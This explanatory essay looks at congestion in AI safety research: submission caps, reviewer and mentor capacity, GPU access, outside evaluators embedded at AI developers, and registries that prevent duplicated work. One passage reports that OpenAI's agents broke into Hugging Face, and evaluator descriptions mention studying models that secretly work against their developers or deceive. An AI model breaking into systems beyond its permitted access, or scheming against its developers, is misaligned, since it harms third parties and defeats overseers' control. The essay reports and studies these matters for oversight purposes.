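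The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* limits how many papers each author may submit per year. A paper with more authors counts less toward each author's limit, so someone who always writes alone may submit two papers a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Active reviewers and editors get twice the limit. This links the work that researchers create for others to the work they do themselves, though it could also encourage them to add authors who contributed little.

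arXiv's new limit took effect on 1 October 2026. Each person may submit two papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls it a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation, after September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. In a fast-moving field, this delay could lead to duplicated work, since other teams can't see a result that is still waiting for a moderator.

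According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on them. But a paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can have different co-authors submit their papers, so a group of five could still post ten a month. A spammer could do the same with a few willing friends, although each would have to put their name on the papers.

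The limit follows several other restrictions. In 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence that they hadn't checked an AI's output. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted whether arXiv could enforce it on so many papers.

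### Can AI improve papers before review?

Authors could use AI to find mistakes before anyone else has to read the paper. For ICLR 2027, Google offered authors free comments from its Paper Assistant Tool during one week in September. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, say that only the authors see the comments and that reviewers don't use them.

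At an earlier conference, ICML, 35% of survey respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said its comments had led them to run new experiments. These are the opinions of authors who chose to answer, and Google helped write the announcement. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of authors and have reviewers count the mistakes without knowing which authors were offered it.

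Even a modest improvement in submissions could help. In the example where only a quarter of submissions were sound, if authors repaired enough papers to raise that share to 35%, the sound share of accepted papers would rise from 57% to 68% with no change in the reviewers. But if authors used the comments only to make unsound papers more convincing, reviewers would accept more unsound papers.

### Who trains the newcomers?

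A mentor can catch problems in a student's project six months before reviewers see the finished paper, such as a question someone has already answered or an experiment that can't distinguish between two explanations. This makes mentors especially useful in a field where people might otherwise repeat each other's work.

The submissions to ICLR and the workshop suggest that many newcomers lack this help. A student working closely with an experienced machine-learning researcher would usually list that researcher as an author, so few such papers should be in the 20% that have no qualified reviewer among their authors. The rise in single-author papers at the interpretability workshop is further evidence. Both are indirect measures, because mentors sometimes advise without becoming authors, and AI tools let experienced researchers do more alone.

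Reviewing and mentoring compete for the same people's time. If a review takes four hours, ICLR's 76,139 reviews took about 305,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for 170 people. Reviewing 60,000 papers would take more than 500 people. Some reviewers are students who learn from the work, but senior researchers who spend more time reviewing AI-written papers have less time for their students.

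Some mentoring happens at conferences. ICLR 2026, which about 7,000 people attended in person, held six round-table sessions with 16 mentors. But a round table can't replace months of supervision, which mostly takes place in university groups, companies and programmes such as MATS.

These programmes can sustain rapid growth only if enough of the people they train go on to train others. Suppose each mentor takes on *s* newcomers a year, a share *f* of them become mentors *T* years later, and a share *d* of existing mentors stop each year. For the number of mentors to grow at the same rate *g* as the field,

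f = (g + d)(1 + g)^(T − 1) / s

For example, suppose each mentor takes three newcomers a year, it takes four years to become a mentor, and 5% of mentors stop each year. The table shows what share of newcomers would have to become mentors at the two growth rates estimated earlier for AI safety. In the last column, the field also recruits experienced people from other subjects each year, equal in number to 10% of its existing mentors.

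| Growth of the field | Share who must become mentors | Share needed with outside recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 15% | 9% |
| 40% a year | 41% | 32% |

At 21% growth, about one newcomer in seven would have to become a mentor, which seems achievable. At 40%, two in five would have to, which seems harder because some will leave the field and others will take jobs that leave no time for supervision. Recruiting professors from machine learning would help at either rate, but less at 40%, because the field would need so many new mentors each year.

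A field could also let people become mentors sooner. If they could mentor after two years instead of four, 21% of newcomers would have to become mentors at the faster growth rate, about half the share needed with a four-year wait. But people with two years' experience have seen fewer projects fail and may not recognise a question that the field has already answered.

Taking on six newcomers instead of three would have the same effect on the number of mentors as doubling the share who become mentors, provided each newcomer learned as much. If mentors had so little time for each newcomer that this share halved, the field would gain no extra mentors, but it would have twice as many beginners whose papers needed reviewers.

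A programme such as MATS could use its records to check whether it is producing mentors quickly enough. It would need to count how many of the people who started in a given year were supervising others four years later. Counting mentors among all its former fellows would give too low a figure, because many of them would have started too recently. If a programme has grown 40% a year for a long time, only about a quarter of its fellows started at least four years ago.

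## Which research inputs run short?

Rival inputs include processors, the hours of mentors and reviewers, the time of company staff who help outside researchers, and the people whose judgements a study needs. If one group hires the only ten virologists willing to grade a chatbot's answers, the next group has to wait for them.

Other inputs are shareable, such as published code, datasets and the weights of open models (the numbers set during training). Rival inputs can also produce shareable ones. Once the first group publishes the virologists' grades, a hundred others can use them. But running a downloaded model still requires a processor, so sharing seldom removes the competition completely.

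Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, are harder to classify. With enough processors, a thousand outsiders could use the same unreleased model at once. But the developer restricts access to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse, and because its employees have to vet each outside team, set up its access and answer its questions.

### Twice the users, six times the wait

Suppose a university's computing cluster runs one job at a time and can finish ten a day on average. Each user submits a job every five days, at random times. Most jobs are short and a few are very long. The standard queueing formula for this case gives the average wait before a job starts, in days, as

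W = a / (c(c − a))

where *a* is the number of jobs that arrive each day and *c* is the number the cluster can finish.

| Users | Jobs a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6 hours |
| 40 | 8 | 9.6 hours |
| 45 | 9 | 22 hours |
| 48 | 9.6 | 58 hours |
| 50 | 10 | Grows without limit |

With 20 users, the cluster is idle 60% of the time, so most jobs start immediately. Doubling the number of users to 40 cuts idle time to 20%, and a burst of jobs then takes much longer to clear.

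A 41st user would wait about 11 hours for each job. Each job would also add 53 hours in total to other users' waits, which the new user has no reason to consider.

If the university replaced the cluster with one twice as fast when its users doubled from 20 to 40, the average wait would fall from 1.6 hours to 48 minutes. Growth can therefore reduce congestion if capacity keeps pace and researchers share one large machine instead of many small ones.

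### How much computing power do academics have?

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer near deadlines. The queueing example assumes that jobs arrive at a steady average rate, so it leaves out deadline rushes.

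Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long academics would need to train Pythia, a family of open language models, from scratch on four GPUs, using the fastest settings the team found.

| Model size (parameters) | Four desktop GPUs (RTX 3090) | Four data-centre GPUs (A100) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days |
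| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days |

Someone with four GPUs for a few days could train only the smallest of these models. Just 17% of respondents trained even small models (under a billion parameters) from scratch, while 57% used GPUs to analyse models. Academics can therefore study finished models much more easily than they can test the effects of changes in training.

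This can leave a popular belief unchecked for years. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, an influential image model, to the mathematical objective used to train it. Three years after the model came out, controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the delay led the field to stop exploring alternatives too soon.

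Their sample was small, and they recruited it through social media and word of mouth, so academics who were short of GPUs may have been more likely to respond. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on much more data: 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and a survey of 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers.

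The share of accepted papers that studied these models rose from 2% to 35% in two years, while most projects kept using one to eight GPUs. Demand for GPUs therefore probably grew mainly because more people started such projects, which lengthens queues on a shared cluster.

The GPU counts are probably too low. Only about 17% of papers gave a count, and in 46% of the 140 papers that Hao, Huang and colleagues could check, the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Accepted papers also don't show which projects researchers gave up for lack of processors.

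### Is computing power the main constraint?

An earlier survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that computing power isn't the main constraint. More respondents named talent than computing power as the factor that most limited their choice of projects, and they rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power. But academics said that their computing needs had outgrown the supply, according to an AIhub interview with the survey team.

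Both answers make sense if researchers choose questions they have the resources to study. Someone who has never had access to a thousand GPUs may not think of an experiment that needs them as a project they rejected.

It is also unclear how much additional processors would improve research. Hao, Huang and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more-cited papers, but richer institutions have other advantages too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined language-processing papers and reached the conclusion in its title. It measured the hardware that papers reported but not how long researchers used it, so it treated a one-hour run and a three-month run on the same eight GPUs as equal.

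Many safety experiments need little computing power. The sparse autoencoders in the random-weights check described earlier took about 12 hours each on a single processor. But four GPUs are not enough to test whether a new training method would stop a frontier model from deceiving its users. These surveys also mostly cover universities and companies, so they provide little information about the non-profits and independent researchers who do much of the work in AI safety.

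### How do outsiders study closed models?

Anyone can pay to send questions to a released model through its developer's API, a connection that lets one program use another. Developers subsidise some of this use. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for researchers at universities, non-profits and other research organisations. If a test had 500 tasks and each attempt cost $2, the full grant would pay for one attempt at each task.

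Anthropic gives free credits for safety topics that it considers a high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Neither company's credits cover unreleased models, and Anthropic attributes this limit to the large number of people in its programme. The restriction matters more when a company releases a model in stages, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it first made GPT-6 Astra available to a limited set of organisations.

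Selected testers get access to models earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model to the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and to outside groups including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in those months to their most capable internal models for a pilot study.

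Testing an AI model when it is nearly finished can be too late, because the model could do harm inside the company developing it long before its release. The danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI developers with the same access as employees.

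In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

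OpenAI chose four groups for a first phase, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Group | Staff and time | Subject | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
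| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | – | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it broke the promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

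The two teams with known sizes have 12 people between them, or 2% of the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 headcount of AI safety. Including the other teams would raise this figure, but embedded access will still reach only a small part of the field. Outsiders also can't count on getting a place by doing good work, because the companies choose their evaluators.

Even researchers who get access can run short of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

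### Has public and charitable support kept up?

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications.

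At the launch, the UK government also promised up to £5 million in cloud credits. Split equally among 60 projects, this would be about £83,000 each, enough to rent six or seven A100s for a year at the long-term price Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024. That is somewhat more computing power than a typical academic has, but far too little to train a frontier model.

An earlier grant programme from the UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications and funded 20, also about 7%. Between the two programmes, the number of grants tripled and applications rose almost as fast. This suggests support roughly kept pace with demand, but the programmes covered different subjects, and larger budgets attract more applicants. The institute had planned another Alignment Project round for summer 2026, but now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, although other academic grants should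 follow (*The Alignment Project*).

Charities offer smaller amounts of computing power. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invited applications until 31 October 2026 for grants, offices and processors at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to people who want to work at a hub in person, so it is less useful to researchers who live far from both cities.

National programmes are larger but serve all of science. The American government started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with 14 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the website AI Compute Access. Khandelwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, then the newest generation.

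A larger total supply may not reach newcomers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities were about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

These figures don't show whether computing power for safety research has grown faster than the number of safety researchers. To find out, we would have to divide the processor hours available to safety projects each year by the number of people who need them. Even if hours per person rose, there could still be a shortage if experiments were getting bigger. If the field grew 40% in a year and the average experiment needed 50% more computing, supply would have to more than double to keep up.

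### Which shortages does the field cause itself?

Safety research is too small to explain the worldwide shortage of processors. Its 600 or so technical staff would use about 2,400 GPUs if each used four. Granted AI's *$195 Billion in One Month*, a vendor's blog post, notes that Meta alone planned to acquire 350,000 H100s. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) in April that even his teams wanted more GPUs than they could get.

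Commercial demand is a more likely cause of high chip prices than growth in AI safety research. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Many other firms therefore compete for the same chips, and a safety group would face nearly the same prices even if its field had not grown.

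Safety researchers who use a university cluster queue behind researchers from elsewhere in the university. Most of those researchers work on subjects other than safety, so the wait results mainly from growth in AI research generally. Safety researchers cause more of the congestion on clusters reserved for safety work.

Secrecy limits access to unreleased models even in a small field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its models could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Once a company agreed to let outsiders in, growth in the field would still make access scarcer, because each additional team would need time from the same employees.

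The field's own growth does more to explain the competition for safety grants, free credits and evaluator places than it does to explain GPU prices. If AI safety had half as many researchers, GPUs would cost about the same, but fewer people would compete for the Alignment Project's 60 grants. Applications might not halve, though, because the project also funds mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, some of whom may have taken up AI safety only because the money was available.

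## What reduces duplicated effort?

Researchers can avoid repeating another team's project only if they hear about it while they can still change their plans. Earlier notice saves more work but is less reliable, because many planned projects are never finished.

### Registering a plan

Medicine has the largest register meant to prevent duplication. Researchers at the University of York opened PROSPERO, a free public database of planned systematic reviews, in 2011. Reducing unplanned duplication was one of its original aims, according to *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO*. Authors enter their question and methods before extracting data from studies, and some journals won't publish an unregistered review. The York team expected about 2,000 registrations a year and received 40,639 in 2020.

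Beresford, Walker and Stewart (2022), in *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations*, examined 1,054 review plans registered during the first year of the pandemic. For 138 of them (13%), a plan for a similar review was already public at the time of submission. The share was 20% for reviews of treatments, where 14 of the repeats were on the drug hydroxychloroquine, and zero for reviews of rehabilitation.

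PROSPERO asks all authors whether a similar review exists. Of the 138, 85 answered that their review was not similar to any other, 48 that it was different enough, and 5 that repetition was needed. Only four explained in their public record why they were repeating the work.

Beresford and colleagues asked all 138 for their reasons and received 41 replies. Thirty-one respondents had found similar reviews and decided that their own was different. Eight said they had searched and found nothing, but some had used terms as broad as "COVID-19". The team repeated the more specific searches and found the earlier plans every time. Authors with a good reason may have been more willing to reply, but most respondents knew about the similar work and went ahead anyway.

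Nobody has shown that registration reduces overlap. The study counts only the overlap that PROSPERO failed to prevent, because authors who found a similar plan and dropped their own would never appear in it. *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* calls the benefit a hypothesis that remains to be confirmed. PROSPERO could test whether registration helps by automatically showing a random half of new applicants the most similar plans, then counting how many in each half changed or withdrew their own.

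Any benefit also depends on how many authors register. Only 25% of reviews of COVID-19 treatments were in PROSPERO, so a team that searched it would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding any particular rival. If four rivals each had that chance of being registered, the team would have found at least one 68% of the time. Searching an incomplete register can therefore still reveal duplication on the most crowded questions.

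PROSPERO has also become less useful as a single place to look. According to *What evidence syntheses reveal about PROSPERO, INPLASY, OSF, the Research Registry*, rapid growth in submissions caused long delays even before the pandemic, and other registries emerged in response to its limitations. A careful author now has to search several databases.

### What happens when entries go stale?

*Unpublished systematic reviews and financial support* (Tsujimoto, Tsujimoto and Kataoka, 2017) followed 326 reviews registered in PROSPERO's first year. More than five years after registration, 85 of them (26%) were still unpublished. If other researchers had avoided the questions these reviews covered, about a quarter of those questions would have gone unanswered.

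PROSPERO's own records didn't make it easy to tell which reviews these were. Of the 241 published reviews, 126 were still marked "unpublished", as were the 85 that really were unpublished, so the label was wrong 60% of the time. *Unpublished systematic reviews and financial support* covers only the register's first year, but *Following 411 Cochrane Protocols to Completion* found a similar problem at Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Authors never completed 71 of the 372 planned reviews in the sample, and the Cochrane Library still listed 37 of those as active.

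A registry could hide each entry unless its team confirmed once a year that they were still working on it. Confirming would take each team a minute, and a newcomer could take over an abandoned question without tracking down its owner.

### A live list of proteins

The US National Institutes of Health created a database, TargetDB, to track work at the structural-genomics centres it funded to map proteins. The centres had to report which proteins they were working on and how far they had got. According to Zimmerman, Grabowski and colleagues (2014), in *Data Management in the Modern Structural Biology and Biomedical Research Environment*, the database's main purpose at first was to prevent duplication between centres.

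*A data management system for structural genomics*, by Raymond, O'Toole and Cygler, describes how a Canadian project used the database in 2004, when 17 laboratories around the world were contributing. Every week, a program compared the project's proteins with everyone else's. When another laboratory had moved a similar protein to a new stage, for example from purification to crystallisation, the program emailed the Canadian researchers. They could then stop work on a protein if someone else was ahead.

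This system had several advantages over PROSPERO. Software can compare two protein sequences exactly, whereas people have to judge whether two medical questions are the same. The database also recorded progress, so users could see whether a project was active or only planned. According to the archive *Protein Structure Initiative*, centres updated their entries weekly or quarterly. The centres also had less to lose by revealing their plans, because they published papers on only a small share of their structures.

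Many targets still overlapped. *The structural genomics experimental pipeline* (2004) found that 61% of target proteins shared at least 30% of their sequence with another target. But this figure includes pairs within one centre as well as between centres, and similar proteins are not necessarily duplicates.

Some of the overlap was probably sensible, because most attempts failed. A target had about a 45% chance of passing each of four steps (cloning, expression, purification and crystallisation), and so about a 4% chance of passing all four. If ten similar proteins each had an independent 4% chance, at least one would pass all four steps 34% of the time.

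The centres' results became more distinctive over time. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that the American programme solved over 1,100 structures in its first phase, of which more than 700 (about 64%) were unlike any known structure. By the end of the second phase it had solved over 4,800, and 85% were unlike any other. TargetDB may have helped, but the programme also deliberately chose proteins from unexplored families, and nobody compared the programme with a similar one that had no database.

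TargetDB and its successors also had gaps. The Structural Genomics Consortium, one of the largest groups, didn't deposit its experimental results in the successor databases. *Recording information on protein complexes in an information management system* describes a separate registry that a project on protein complexes built because TargetDB defined a target as a single protein. The reporting requirement covered the funded centres but not the ordinary laboratories that were racing one another in secret.

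### Problem lists and field maps

A list of open problems can spread newcomers out, but only if they can see which problems others have taken. If 20 newcomers each pick one problem at random from a list of 40, they will cover about 16 of them on average. If the list had a column where people put their names, they could cover 20. Anthropic's 2025 list has no such column.

People will read the column without adding to it unless signing up benefits them. The list's owner could offer advice, data or introductions to others working on related problems. Claims should also expire, for the same reason that registry entries should.

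A field map shows who is already working on what. The yearly shallow review of technical AI safety sorts projects into research agendas and often estimates how many people work on each. These estimates can reveal crowding and help funders find agendas with very few people. The review is less useful for spotting duplicated work. The three teams that separately compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes around the start of 2025 would all have appeared under the same heading, which alone would not have shown that they were making the same comparison.

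Maps also go out of date quickly. In a field growing 40% a year, at least 29% of the people joined in the past year, so a year-old map leaves them out. Headcounts can encourage herding as well, because a newcomer may take a large number as a recommendation.

### Sharing unfinished work

Once a project is under way, short public notes can save others from repeating its failures. In early 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, published brief accounts of work that didn't yet meet its standard for a paper. One described attempts to study SAEs on small artificial models with known internal workings. The team had various difficulties with one kind of model and found another too simple to be informative about language models.

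Teams that write such notes can establish that they had an idea first, receive corrections early and attract collaborators. But a hasty negative result can discourage people from using a good method. Google DeepMind's team found that one of Anthropic's training techniques did badly until they modified it, so a note written before then could have been misleading. The team tried to limit this danger by stating how confident they were in each result and warning that some were probably wrong.

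The same post mentioned a forthcoming paper on an improved SAE design but did not describe the design. A rival working on SAE designs would have known that a paper was coming, but not whether it contained the same idea.

Teams that don't want to publish their plans could share them privately. A company might let selected outsiders see unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement, so that they don't spend a year reproducing it. This would be hard for academics, who need to publish, and each additional person with access would make a leak more likely. A researcher who has seen a company's plans may also struggle to prove later that a similar idea was their own.

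Two teams that discover an overlap can merge, divide the questions between them, or agree to publish at the same time. Whether they should merge depends partly on how others will assign credit. In structural biology, scooped papers receive 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them, so two evenly matched teams that race can each expect about 90% of a winner's citations. If they merge and their joint paper is cited as often as a winner's, each team does slightly better, provided that employers give both full credit. If employers split the credit between them, each team gets only 50% and would do better to race, even though merging could free half the researchers for other work.

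### Credit for second place

Journals that protect scooped authors give future teams less reason to rush or hide their projects, although they can't undo the duplication that has already happened. *PLOS Biology* considers papers that confirm or extend a study published up to six months earlier, and *eLife* doesn't count a rival's paper against authors if it comes out while theirs is under review.

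Such protection could matter in structural biology, where most of the penalty for being scooped comes from which journal accepts the paper. If leading journals stopped rejecting papers for being scooped, much of the penalty might disappear. But editors would have to apply the policy consistently, and authors would have to trust them to do so. Structural biologists overestimate the penalty for being scooped, so the policy might do little unless journals also publicised how many scooped papers they accept.

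Registered reports address duplication before a study begins. Authors send a journal their question and method, reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the result, even if it is negative, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers may notice that another team has already answered the question. The process suits a two-year clinical study better than much of machine learning, because if reviewers need three months to assess a two-month experiment, a rival can finish before the authors have permission to begin. The plan also helps other teams only if the journal makes it public.

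### Can researchers publish failures at NeurIPS?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has added two routes that could help make unpublished work public. NeurIPS (2026) asks main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each type.

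NeurIPS sets a high standard for negative results. Its reviewing guidelines require the finding to contradict a popular view on an important question, and the analysis to go deeper than observing that an experiment didn't work. A careful 2024 paper showing that SAEs did worse than linear probes might have qualified, but a report that a plausible new SAE design brought no improvement probably wouldn't have. Other teams are most likely to repeat ordinary failures like that one, and a workshop or an informal progress update would be a better place to report them.

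The other route, for replications, is NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which invites studies that confirm earlier results as well as those that fail to reproduce them. Researchers must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and can then present it at the conference. This gives replicators some of the credit they usually lack.

However, the track only accepts replications of papers that appeared at a leading conference or in a leading journal since 2025. This rules out replications of the two 2023 SAE papers and of AI safety benchmarks that circulate only as preprints. Much of the work that safety researchers depend on is therefore ineligible.

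### What can funders do?

Funders see research plans months before anyone else, but each sees only its own applications. The UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, which makes about 320,000 possible pairs. Comparing them with 300 applications at another funder would add 240,000. Software could pick out the most similar pairs for staff to check, since there are too many to read. When two proposals overlap, the funders could introduce the teams, ask one of them to change its question, or deliberately pay for both.

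Applicants would have to consent, and many would worry about their ideas leaking. Funders should also avoid exchanging opinions along with the plans. Suppose each of three funders has a 20% chance of supporting an unusual proposal. If they judge it independently, at least one will support it 49% of the time. If the second and third follow the first, its chance is only 20%. Sharing titles and summaries but not scores would help keep their judgements independent.

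Funders can also reserve money for topics that few people study. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two methods, competition for credit splits the researchers 7–3, although 6–4 would be slightly better. A funder would have to make the less popular method just over a fifth more rewarding to move one more person, and this would raise the expected number of successes by less than 2%.

The benefit is larger in the version with a harder problem, where all 33 researchers stay on the first method. Moving ten of them to the second would raise the expected number of successes by 9%, but the funder would have to make the second method about 50% more rewarding to keep them there. Reserved money is therefore most useful in crowded fields, where there also has to be enough of it to compensate people for leaving a popular topic.

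A topic can also be unpopular because it is unpromising. And if the money is attractive enough, researchers will present work on popular topics as if it were on unpopular ones. A funder can reduce both problems by asking what evidence would show that the topic deserves more researchers, and by ending support if that evidence doesn't appear.

### Does coordination do harm?

Many researchers fear that if they announce a plan, a rival will steal it. Structural biologists overestimate their risk of being scooped, but that risk was measured in a field where most teams keep their plans secret, and it might be different if they published them. A small group with one machine has more to fear than a large laboratory that could finish the same project in half the time. Registries could let small groups keep their methods private and publish only the question and a contact address, but other researchers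 would then find it harder to judge whether their projects overlap.

Coordination could also discourage useful replication, if researchers treat every registered question as belonging to whoever registered it. The 13% of COVID-19 reviews that overlapped with earlier plans were not all wasted, since some authors said that previous reviews were poor or that new studies were appearing quickly. A good registry would let people repeat a study openly and ask them to explain why. PROSPERO encourages such explanations, but hardly anyone gives them.

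Checking for duplication also takes time. If a year-long project has a 3% chance of repeating another team's work, and checking would catch half of such cases, it saves 0.18 months on average, or about four working days. That justifies an afternoon of searching and emailing a few people, but not a weekly coordination meeting. If the chance of duplication is 20%, as it might be just after a famous laboratory releases a new model, checking saves about five weeks on average.

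The most serious objection to coordination is that whoever coordinates a field may impose a fashion of their own. Open Philanthropy's advice on which AI safety topics to study carries this risk, because few other funders could make up for its mistakes. A central body can reduce the risk by collecting everyone's plans without choosing between them. TargetDB, for example, supplied information and left each laboratory to decide whether to stop.

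### Hundreds or thousands of people?

In a field of a few hundred people, informal methods are usually enough. One person can make a useful map of the field in a few weeks, and a newcomer can ask someone at each major group whether anyone has tried an idea. A formal registry would probably have too few entries on any one question to be worth maintaining.

These methods stop working in a field of thousands, where no one knows everybody. Such a field needs automatic matching, regular updates and a reason to take part, all of which TargetDB had. Scoop protection and funders' comparisons also become more useful as more strangers work on the same questions. Limits on submissions protect reviewers but do little to stop two teams from doing the same research.

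AI safety's roughly 120 specialist organisations could still keep track of one another through maps and progress notes, but most new authors have no obvious tie to them and may not know whom to ask. A searchable list of current projects would help these authors most, especially for popular experimental questions, where overlapping projects are easy to recognise.

AI search tools have made related work easier to find, because they can match ideas that different authors describe in different words. A researcher can now check a draft plan against thousands of papers in minutes. But these tools can't find a project that nobody has mentioned in public, and they may miss failures reported only in forum posts.

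Better search also won't help researchers who already know about the overlap. Of the 41 authors who answered the PROSPERO survey, at most eight had missed an earlier plan. Nor is there any sign in machine-learning papers that easier search has reduced repetition so far. Matching passages increased through 2025, though AI-written prose may explain part of the rise.
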